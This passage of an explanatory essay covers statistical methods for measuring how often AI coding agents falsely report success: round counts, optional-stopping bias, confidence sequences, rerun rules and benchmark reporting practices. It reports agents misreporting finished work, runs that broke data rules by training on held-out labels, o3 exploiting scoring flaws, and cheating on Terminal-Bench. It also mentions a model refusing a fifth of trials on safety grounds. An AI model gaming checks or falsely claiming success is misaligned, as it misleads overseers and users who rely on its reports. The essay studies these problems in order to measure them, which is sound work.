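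All ten rounds used the same 500 tasks, so σ excludes differences between tasks, and the round counts apply only to claims about those tasks. A smaller suite would need more rounds. With 50 tasks of the same kind, σ would be about 4.7 points, and detecting a 2-point gain would take 89 rounds instead of 9.

The smallest entries are too low because the formula treats σ as known. An evaluator with two rounds per agent must estimate σ from four totals, and a t-test on those totals requires a gap of 4.3 standard errors instead of 1.96. If σ is 1.5 points, the required gap is about 6.5 points, so the test would usually miss a true gain of 5. Comparing results task by task avoids much of this problem, since hundreds of tasks give a better estimate of the variation than four totals.

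False-success rates usually vary less than these pass rates because they are closer to zero. With a ρ of 0.5, showing a drop from 10% to 8% on the same tasks would take about 1,600 runs per agent. Reaching that number takes 4 rounds of a 500-task benchmark or 33 rounds of a 50-task one.

### Six agents, 52 runs each

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka repeated one task many times, so their data show directly how often a small comparison picks the wrong agent. In their flight-delay task, the agent can run up to 40 experiments to improve the program it receives. A separate program then scores the result on a million flights the agent never saw. The score is AUC (also called AUROC), the chance of ranking a random late flight above a random punctual one. The original program scores 0.7148.

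The six pairings combined the harnesses pi, OpenCode and Hermes with the models GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash. Almost every run improved on the original program. The pairings' averages ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, and this spread of 0.0095 is smaller than the typical run-to-run standard deviation of 0.0107.

To see what a smaller study would have found, the two researchers took every possible set of three runs from one pairing and compared its average with that of every such set from another pairing on the same model. The weaker pairing came out ahead in 28% to 44% of these comparisons, depending on the two pairings, whereas a coin toss would pick the weaker one 50% of the time.

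They estimated the runs needed for each comparison as 16 × SD² / gap², a rounded version of the same formula.

| Comparison | Gap in AUC | Runs per pairing or model |
|---|---|---|
| Best and worst of the six pairings | 0.0095 | about 20 |
| GLM-5.3 and the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0091 | 21 |
| Best and worst harness on GLM-5.3 | 0.0067 | 39 |
| Best and worst harness on DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.0053 | 66 |
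| Best and worst harness on GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0039 | 113 |

The GLM-5.3 rows come from a follow-up with 156 more runs. The round counts are based on observed gaps, and every gap except the one for the change of model is the widest of its kind, so the counts are illustrations and may be too low. For a new comparison, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka recommend using the smallest difference that would change a decision.

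### The runs that broke the rules

Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, and these included the seven highest scores in the study. Five trained the program on labelled flights reserved for evaluation, and five calculated inputs from the batch of flights the program was supposed to predict. Excluding all ten lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but changed the spread between pairings only from 0.0098 to 0.0095. The ten runs therefore had little effect on the averages, but anyone who selected the highest-scoring run would have chosen one that broke the rules.

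Rule-breaking is a yes-or-no outcome, so it is closer to a false success than AUC is. Even the most extreme pairings, with 5 violations in 52 runs and none in 52, do not differ significantly at the 5% level (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.057). In the follow-up, 12 of 156 runs with the larger model failed to deliver a usable program that followed the rules, compared with 6 of 156 with the smaller one. That difference is not significant either (p = 0.22), and detecting one of that size reliably would take about 573 runs of each model.

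### Picking a good result and ranking agents

Three runs are too few to rank these agents, but they are enough to get a better program than a single run would give. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated the effect of running an agent three times, rejecting any program that broke the rules, and keeping the one with the best score on the evaluation flights. The median score on the unseen flights rose by 0.0081 compared with a single run, nearly as much as the gain from switching to the larger model. With ten runs, it rose by 0.0136. At the prices they used, three runs cost about $2 and ten about $8, not including the work of checking for rule-breaking.

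This works because picking a program only requires the team to compare a few finished programs, and it can score each of them accurately. It doesn't matter whether the best one came from the better agent or from a lucky run. Ranking the agents requires the team to estimate each agent's average over all the runs it might produce, and luck in a few runs can easily hide a small difference between those averages.

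The same approach can protect users from false successes if they have an independent check, because a team can run an agent three times and keep a result that passes. Without such a check, the team has only the agent's own reports and can't tell a false success from a true one. In either case, three attempts give little evidence about which agent has the lower false-success rate.

The study covers one task, so it can't show how the agents would compare on others, or how much of their variation would come from differences between tasks. Even on that task, when the researchers scored the same programs on flights from the following year, the spread between pairings fell to 0.0021 and the standard deviation to 0.0060. By their formula, even the widest gap would then take about 131 runs of each pairing instead of 20.

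The study's run counts also come from a continuous score of how good each result was, whereas a false-success count records only yes or no. In the main comparisons, the gaps between harnesses were about 0.4 to 0.6 of a single run's standard deviation, but the gap between false-success rates of 5% and 10% is only about 0.19. The study therefore needed 39 to 113 runs per agent to compare harnesses, while telling those two rates apart takes 432 independent runs, or about 216 on shared tasks with a ρ of 0.5.

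## When to stop and what to publish

The round counts so far assume that the evaluator chose them before seeing any results. In practice, results arrive one round at a time, and the evaluator may be tempted to stop when they look good.

### How the stopping point changes the rate

If an agent's true false-success rate is 10%, a round of 10 runs has a 35% chance of being clean, meaning it shows no false successes. The chance of at least one clean round in three is 1 − 0.65³, or 72%. An evaluator who runs up to three rounds and publishes a clean one can therefore report a 0% rate most of the time without altering any results.

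| What the evaluator does (true rate 10%) | Average published rate |
|---|---|
| Runs three rounds and pools them | 10% |
| Stops at the first clean round, or after three, and pools everything | 7.5% |
| Runs three rounds and publishes the best | 3.0% |
| Runs one task at a time until the first false success, then publishes "1 in n" | 26% |

Pooling the rounds doesn't fully remove the bias from stopping early. If the first round has no false successes, the evaluation ends at 0% and no later round can raise that figure, whereas a bad first round leads to more rounds, which usually lower the rate. The last row has the opposite bias, which could mislead someone who sets out to show that an agent is unreliable.

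The upper bound also fails. It is 26% for a round of 10 clean runs and should fall below the true rate at most 5% of the time, but an agent whose true rate is just above 26% has a 14% chance of at least one clean round in three.

Stopping for a reason unrelated to the results does not cause this bias. If a provider withdraws the model halfway through, as happened in the browser-agent study, the estimate from the completed rounds is less precise but still unbiased.

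### Fixing the number of rounds

The simplest sound procedure is to use the formula to calculate the number of rounds needed for a stated precision, record that number with a date, then run all the rounds and pool their results. The evaluator can still look at early results to catch a broken check, as long as they don't use the false-success count to decide when to stop.

Stopping at the planned number of rounds is harder when the false-success rate ends just above some limit and somebody asks for two more rounds. If they would not have asked had the rate been just below the limit, the extra rounds are optional stopping. The evaluator can publish the planned result as it stands, or start a new evaluation with its own fixed number of rounds and report both results.

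### Looking after every round

A team may want to stop after three rounds instead of nine if the early results are clear enough, but an ordinary confidence interval doesn't allow for this. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the interval's guarantee holds only at a number of observations set in advance, and may fail when the data determine when to stop.

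Suppose a team runs up to five rounds of 50 tasks each. After each round, it calculates the ordinary 95% upper bound on the false-success rate from all tasks so far, and it stops once the bound is 6% or lower. If the agent's true rate is just above 6%, the team should wrongly conclude that the rate is 6% or lower in at most 5% of evaluations. Because it checks the bound up to five times, it makes this error in about 11%.

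The remedy is to give each look a smaller share of the permitted error. If the total is α, look k can have

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\alpha}{k(k+1)} = \alpha\left(\frac{1}{k}-\frac{1}{k+1}\right)$$

After K looks, these allowances add up to α(1 − 1/(K + 1)), because everything in the sum cancels except the first and last terms. This total never reaches α. The chance that at least one bound is wrong can't exceed it, so the team can look as often as it likes and stop at any time.

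With α at 5%, the first look has an allowance of 2.5%. After a round of 50 tasks with no false successes, the upper bound on the false-success rate is therefore 1 − 0.025^(1/50), or 7.1%, instead of the 5.8% it would be if the first look used the full 5%.

| Look | Allowance | Clean runs so far | Bound if this is the only look | Bound with repeated looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 50 | 5.8% | 7.1% |
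| 2 | 0.83% | 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 0.42% | 150 | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 0.17% | 250 | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| 9 | 0.06% | 450 | 0.7% | 1.7% |

When there are false successes, the same allowances work with the exact binomial method. With 2 false successes in 100 rounds at the second look, the upper bound is 8.4%, compared with 6.2% without the allowance.

If the team knows it will look at most three times, it can instead split the error equally among the looks. The bound after one clean round is a little higher, at 7.9%, but after three clean rounds it is 2.7% instead of 3.6%. Either schedule works if the team chooses it before the first round.

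The smaller allowances keep the bound valid but don't correct the rate. A team that stops after a good round will still publish a rate that is too low on average, so it needs to publish the bound and the stopping rule next to the rate.

### Confidence sequences

The general name for a set of intervals that stays valid under repeated looks is a *confidence sequence*. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define it as a sequence of confidence intervals that is valid at all times over an unlimited horizon. If CIₜ is the interval after t observations and μ is the true value, then

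$$P(\mu \in CI_t \text{ for every } t) \geq 1-\alpha$$

An ordinary interval promises this only for one t. Howard and colleagues construct sequences whose widths shrink to zero as data accumulate.

Some confidence intervals are too wide to be useful for rare outcomes. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing claims about the inner workings of neural networks, allows a look at the results after every observation. It assigns the look after observation n an error probability of 6δ/(π²n²), where δ is the total across all looks, and combines this with Hoeffding's inequality, a bound that works for any score between 0 and 1. With δ set to 5%, the interval after 450 runs still extends 13.5 percentage points to either side. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for how little a rate near zero varies from sample to sample. For false successes, exact bounds at a few planned looks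 are much tighter.

Evaluators of agents have begun to use sequential methods. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) applied them to agents playing games with hidden information, and stopped when the interval for the average payoff was narrow enough. *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (2026) compared the changes that Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 made to speed up NetworkX, a Python library. It timed pairs of runs, before and after each change. It looked at the results after 10 pairs and then after every 5 more, and stopped when an *e-value* reached 100 or at 150 pairs. An e-value is a running measure of evidence. If a change has no effect, its e-value averages at most 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. Readers can check every part of this rule, which allows up to 29 looks.

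### Reruns after a crash

The evaluator may repeat a run only if it had a logged fault that the agent could not have caused, under the exclusion rule written before the first round. The evaluator also has to apply that rule to every run, whatever its outcome, and it is easy to apply it unevenly by accident.

Suppose 45 of 450 runs are false successes, and the evaluator searches only those 45 for signs of slow servers, finds signs in 15, and runs those 15 again. At a true rate of 10%, the replacements contain one or two false successes, so the published rate falls from 10% to about 7%. Slow servers probably affected a third of the other runs too, but the evaluator didn't check those. The evaluator can avoid this bias by using a program that flags faults from the logs of every run before anyone sees the results.

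Infrastructure errors would affect about 26 runs in a 450-run evaluation at the 5.8% rate that Anthropic measured under strict resource limits.

Jarmak recommends logging each retry as a new attempt under the same piece of work and never changing a recorded verdict. Each verdict stays attached to the code version, checker version and environment that produced it. She also separates whether the checker ran properly from whether its judgement is right. If only the checker crashed, the evaluator should rerun just the checker on the saved code, because rerunning the agent would give it a second chance.

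The official Terminal-Bench 2.1 ranking enforces something similar, according to Harbor's instructions, *Submit to a leaderboard*. Submitters upload reruns as a new job next to the old one, and generally can't edit or delete a job after submitting it. The jobs are public. In *Terminal Bench 2.0*, a database analysis of 10,947 results from 27 submissions to the previous version, simonw (2026) was able to count errors in a separate column.

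Some tasks crash every time, so reruns need a limit, say two. A run that still crashes after that stays in the total as a missing outcome. The evaluator can then report the false-success rate twice, once counting every missing run as a false success and once counting none of them.

### What developers and leaderboards publish

Anthropic averages five attempts for most scores in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. According to Digital Applied (2026), the card for Claude Fable 5 uses five trials unless it notes otherwise and includes competitors' self-reported scores without rerunning the tests. *Section 6*, a summary of the earlier card for Claude Mythos Preview, also reports five trials, but its table contains only single figures, such as 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified. Five attempts are enough to calculate a spread, so the table could include one without any more runs.

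OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports its headline scores as single figures, including 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 100% on ExploitBench. A score of 100% is a clean round, and if it came from 50 independent runs, a failure rate of up to 5.8% would still be plausible.

Published figures can also change. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared versions of the same announcement. The announcement's score for a competitor, Claude Fable 5.1, was 87.8% soon after publication, 78% three hours later and 83% the next day. OpenAI said it always verifies results before publication and that adjustments between a draft and the final version are normal, but these changes came after publication. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 has a dated list of corrections, which at least lets readers see what changed.

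A search found no comparable statement of trial counts from Google or METR, or for the SWE-bench leaderboards, though one may exist. Practice may also have changed since these reports, because TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists newer flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. METR set a useful precedent in its evaluation of o3, an older OpenAI model. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka recount that METR found o3 had exploited flaws in the scoring in 7 of 164 attempts on one set of tasks, and disclosed that counting those attempts would have put o3 well beyond expert performance.

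Terminal-Bench has the clearest rules. Harbor accepts a submission only if it has at least five trials per task and no custom time or resource limits. After several cases of cheating, Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* also required a transcript of every passing trial and gave a score of zero to trials that exploit a loophole. An evaluator reporting a false-success rate also has to publish the transcripts of failed trials, because false successes are failed runs.

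Terminal-Bench's current leaderboard shows a ± beside every score but doesn't define it. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* describes the earlier version's ranges as 95% confidence intervals. The top entry is 83.8% ± 1.2%. Five runs of each of version 2.0's 89 tasks would give a standard error of about 1.7 points if all tasks were equally hard, and a larger one if they varied in difficulty and the score were meant to apply to similar tasks. The ± 1.2 must therefore leave out differences between tasks, the omission Wang criticised. It is also too wide to separate the top entry from the next one, at 83.1%.

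Settings can matter more than the spread. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) gives three scores for GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1: 88% from OpenAI, 83% from Anthropic's run in another harness, and about 81% from the leaderboard's reproduction. In Anthropic's runs of Fable 5, the model refused 20.9% of trials on safety grounds, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over. If a false-success rate included those trials, about a fifth of the reports would come partly from a different model. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points until the configurations are documented and matched.

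Research papers vary more in how many rounds they use. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite a study of harness design that ran each setting once per task, another that averaged three attempts, and guidance to run the benchmark MLE-bench at least three times. Bjarnason and colleagues ran ten rounds, which is unusual.

### Three rounds for some models and one for others

*EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, October 2026) is a good example of partial repetition with accurate labels. It gave 14 models 32 web applications to build, each through ten successive requests. After every request, a second agent tested the result in a browser. The main score, Grade, runs from 0 to 1 and gives less credit for work that follows a poor result, since a real user might have given up by then.

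Nukrai and colleagues ran the seven closed models three times and the seven open ones once. The standard deviation of a closed model's Grade across its three rounds ranged from 0.004 for Fable 5 to 0.043 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Opus 4.8 scored 0.608 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.607, a gap they call "within noise". They also decline to rank Fable 5 (0.694) above the open model Kimi K3 (0.684).

Nukrai and colleagues are right about both, and the noise is probably somewhat larger than their standard deviations suggest. They calculate these by dividing the sum of squared deviations by the number of rounds rather than by one less, which with three rounds makes them about 18% too small as estimates of the underlying spread. After correcting this, a gap between Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 would have to be about 0.07 to be significant in a t-test. Three rounds of each are too few to rely on a gap of 0.05, even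 though Nukrai and colleagues suggest that this is about two standard deviations for the noisiest models.

The open models have no measured spread, so a reader can't tell whether Kimi K3 is as steady as Fable 5 or as erratic as GPT-5.6 Luna. Money may not have been what prevented more rounds. If the cost per sample in *EvoWeb* means the cost per application, as it seems to, two more rounds of all seven open models would have cost about $1,250, less than the $1,380 for three rounds of Fable 5 alone. This estimate excludes the browser tests, which take about 20 hours per model on one machine.

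### The case for a single round

The usual arguments for a single round are cost and the size of the suite.

A large benchmark can justify running a single round when the aim is to estimate one rate. At a 10% false-success rate and a ρ of 0.5, one round of 500 tasks has a margin of 1.9 points for those tasks and 2.6 for similar ones. Three rounds would triple the cost and reduce the margin for similar tasks only to 2.1. But a single round can't reveal drift, and it is much less reliable for comparing agents. Even with 500 tasks, the best and worst scores from Bjarnason and colleagues' identical rounds differed by more than the scores of many agents ranked on leaderboards.

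The cost argument depends heavily on the benchmark. On Terminal-Bench's leaderboard, entries cost between $134 and $2,059, with a median of $287. If each entry has the minimum five trials per task, one round of the median entry costs about $57, and going from one round to five adds about $230. For most organisations that publish a score, that is small next to the cost of the staff time the evaluation takes. At the top of the range, the four extra rounds cost about $1,650. The argument is stronger for tasks that take an agent days or need human graders, and for individuals who pay for their own runs.

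Even then, with a small budget, publishing a wide interval is better than publishing none. Reporting "3 of 50 in one round, 95% interval 2% to 16%" takes no more work than reporting "6%".

### A completed report

The evaluation below is invented. Its 50 tasks and nine rounds match the running example for a 2-point margin.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | How often this agent falsely reports success on these 50 tasks |
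| Definition | The agent calls the submit tool with status "done" and the hidden tests fail |
| False successes in each round | 4, 6, 3, 5, 7, 4, 5, 6, 5 |
| Denominator | All 450 runs |
| Outcomes | 342 true successes, 3 unclaimed successes, 45 false successes, 48 honest failures, 12 runs with no report |
| Pooled rate | 45 of 450, or 10.0% |
| 95% interval, these tasks | 8.2% to 11.8% |
| 95% interval, similar tasks | 3.4% to 16.6%, if the tasks are a random sample |
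| Other denominators | 43% of failed runs, 11.6% of success claims |
| Results by task | 38 tasks had no false successes, 4 had one, 1 had two, 2 had three, 3 had four, five and six, and 2 had nine. A public file lists all 450 outcomes |
| Variation between rounds | Cochran's Q = 6.2 on 8 degrees of freedom, p = 0.63 |
| Checker error | All 50 reference solutions passed and the do-nothing agent failed every task. Reviewers read all 45 false successes and found 3 to be correct work. They read 60 of the 342 true successes and found 1 to be wrong |
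| Settings | Exact model name, provider and harness version; high reasoning effort; temperature not adjustable; 8 GB of memory guaranteed, limit of 24 GB; 60 minutes and 200 steps per run |
| Dates | 2 to 12 November 2026, one round each weekday, alternating morning and evening |
| Exclusions | 455 runs started. A host machine failed during 5, and each had one rerun. Logs of all 455 are public. If all 5 had been false successes, the rate would be at most 11.1% |
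| Stopping rule | Nine rounds, fixed on 26 October. No round left out |

The interval for these tasks uses the variation between attempts, as in the earlier pilot calculation, and the interval for similar tasks uses the spread of the 50 task rates.

The checker error is the weakest entry. Removing the 3 correct solutions leaves 42 false successes. One wrong solution among 60 apparent true successes suggests about 6 more among all 342, which would bring the false-success rate to 10.7%. But the Wilson interval for 1 in 60 gives a range of 1 to 30 missed false successes, and 30 would add almost 7 percentage points. Chance variation between attempts accounts for less than 2 points. Reading another 140 passing runs would therefore improve this report more than adding a tenth round. If 3 of the 200 solutions read were wrong, the likely range would shrink to about 2 to 15 missed false successes.

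*EvoWeb* is an example of a published checker audit. People scored 300 browser tests without seeing the automatic verdict, and the paper reports the count for each combination of human score and automatic verdict. Of the 62 tests that people marked as failed, the automatic check fully passed 7. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka give a similar account of their exclusions. In their first study, they started 116 runs, of which 113 delivered a program and 103 received a score. They also published their reason for clearing each suspicious program, including a borderline one in a later study whose removal would have changed the main comparison by only 0.0001.

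### Questions for a reader of someone else's rate

- How many false successes were there, in how many runs, on how many different tasks?
- Is the denominator all runs, failed runs or claims of success?
- Who decided the number of rounds, and had they already seen results?
- Did every completed round go into the total?
- Does the interval cover only these tasks, or similar tasks too?
- Which runs did the evaluator repeat or exclude, and did the same rule apply to successes?
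- How often does the check reject correct work or accept wrong work, and how does the evaluator know?
- Did one model in one harness produce all the runs, under settings close to the reader's own?
- If the rate is zero, could the scoring program have recorded a false success at all?
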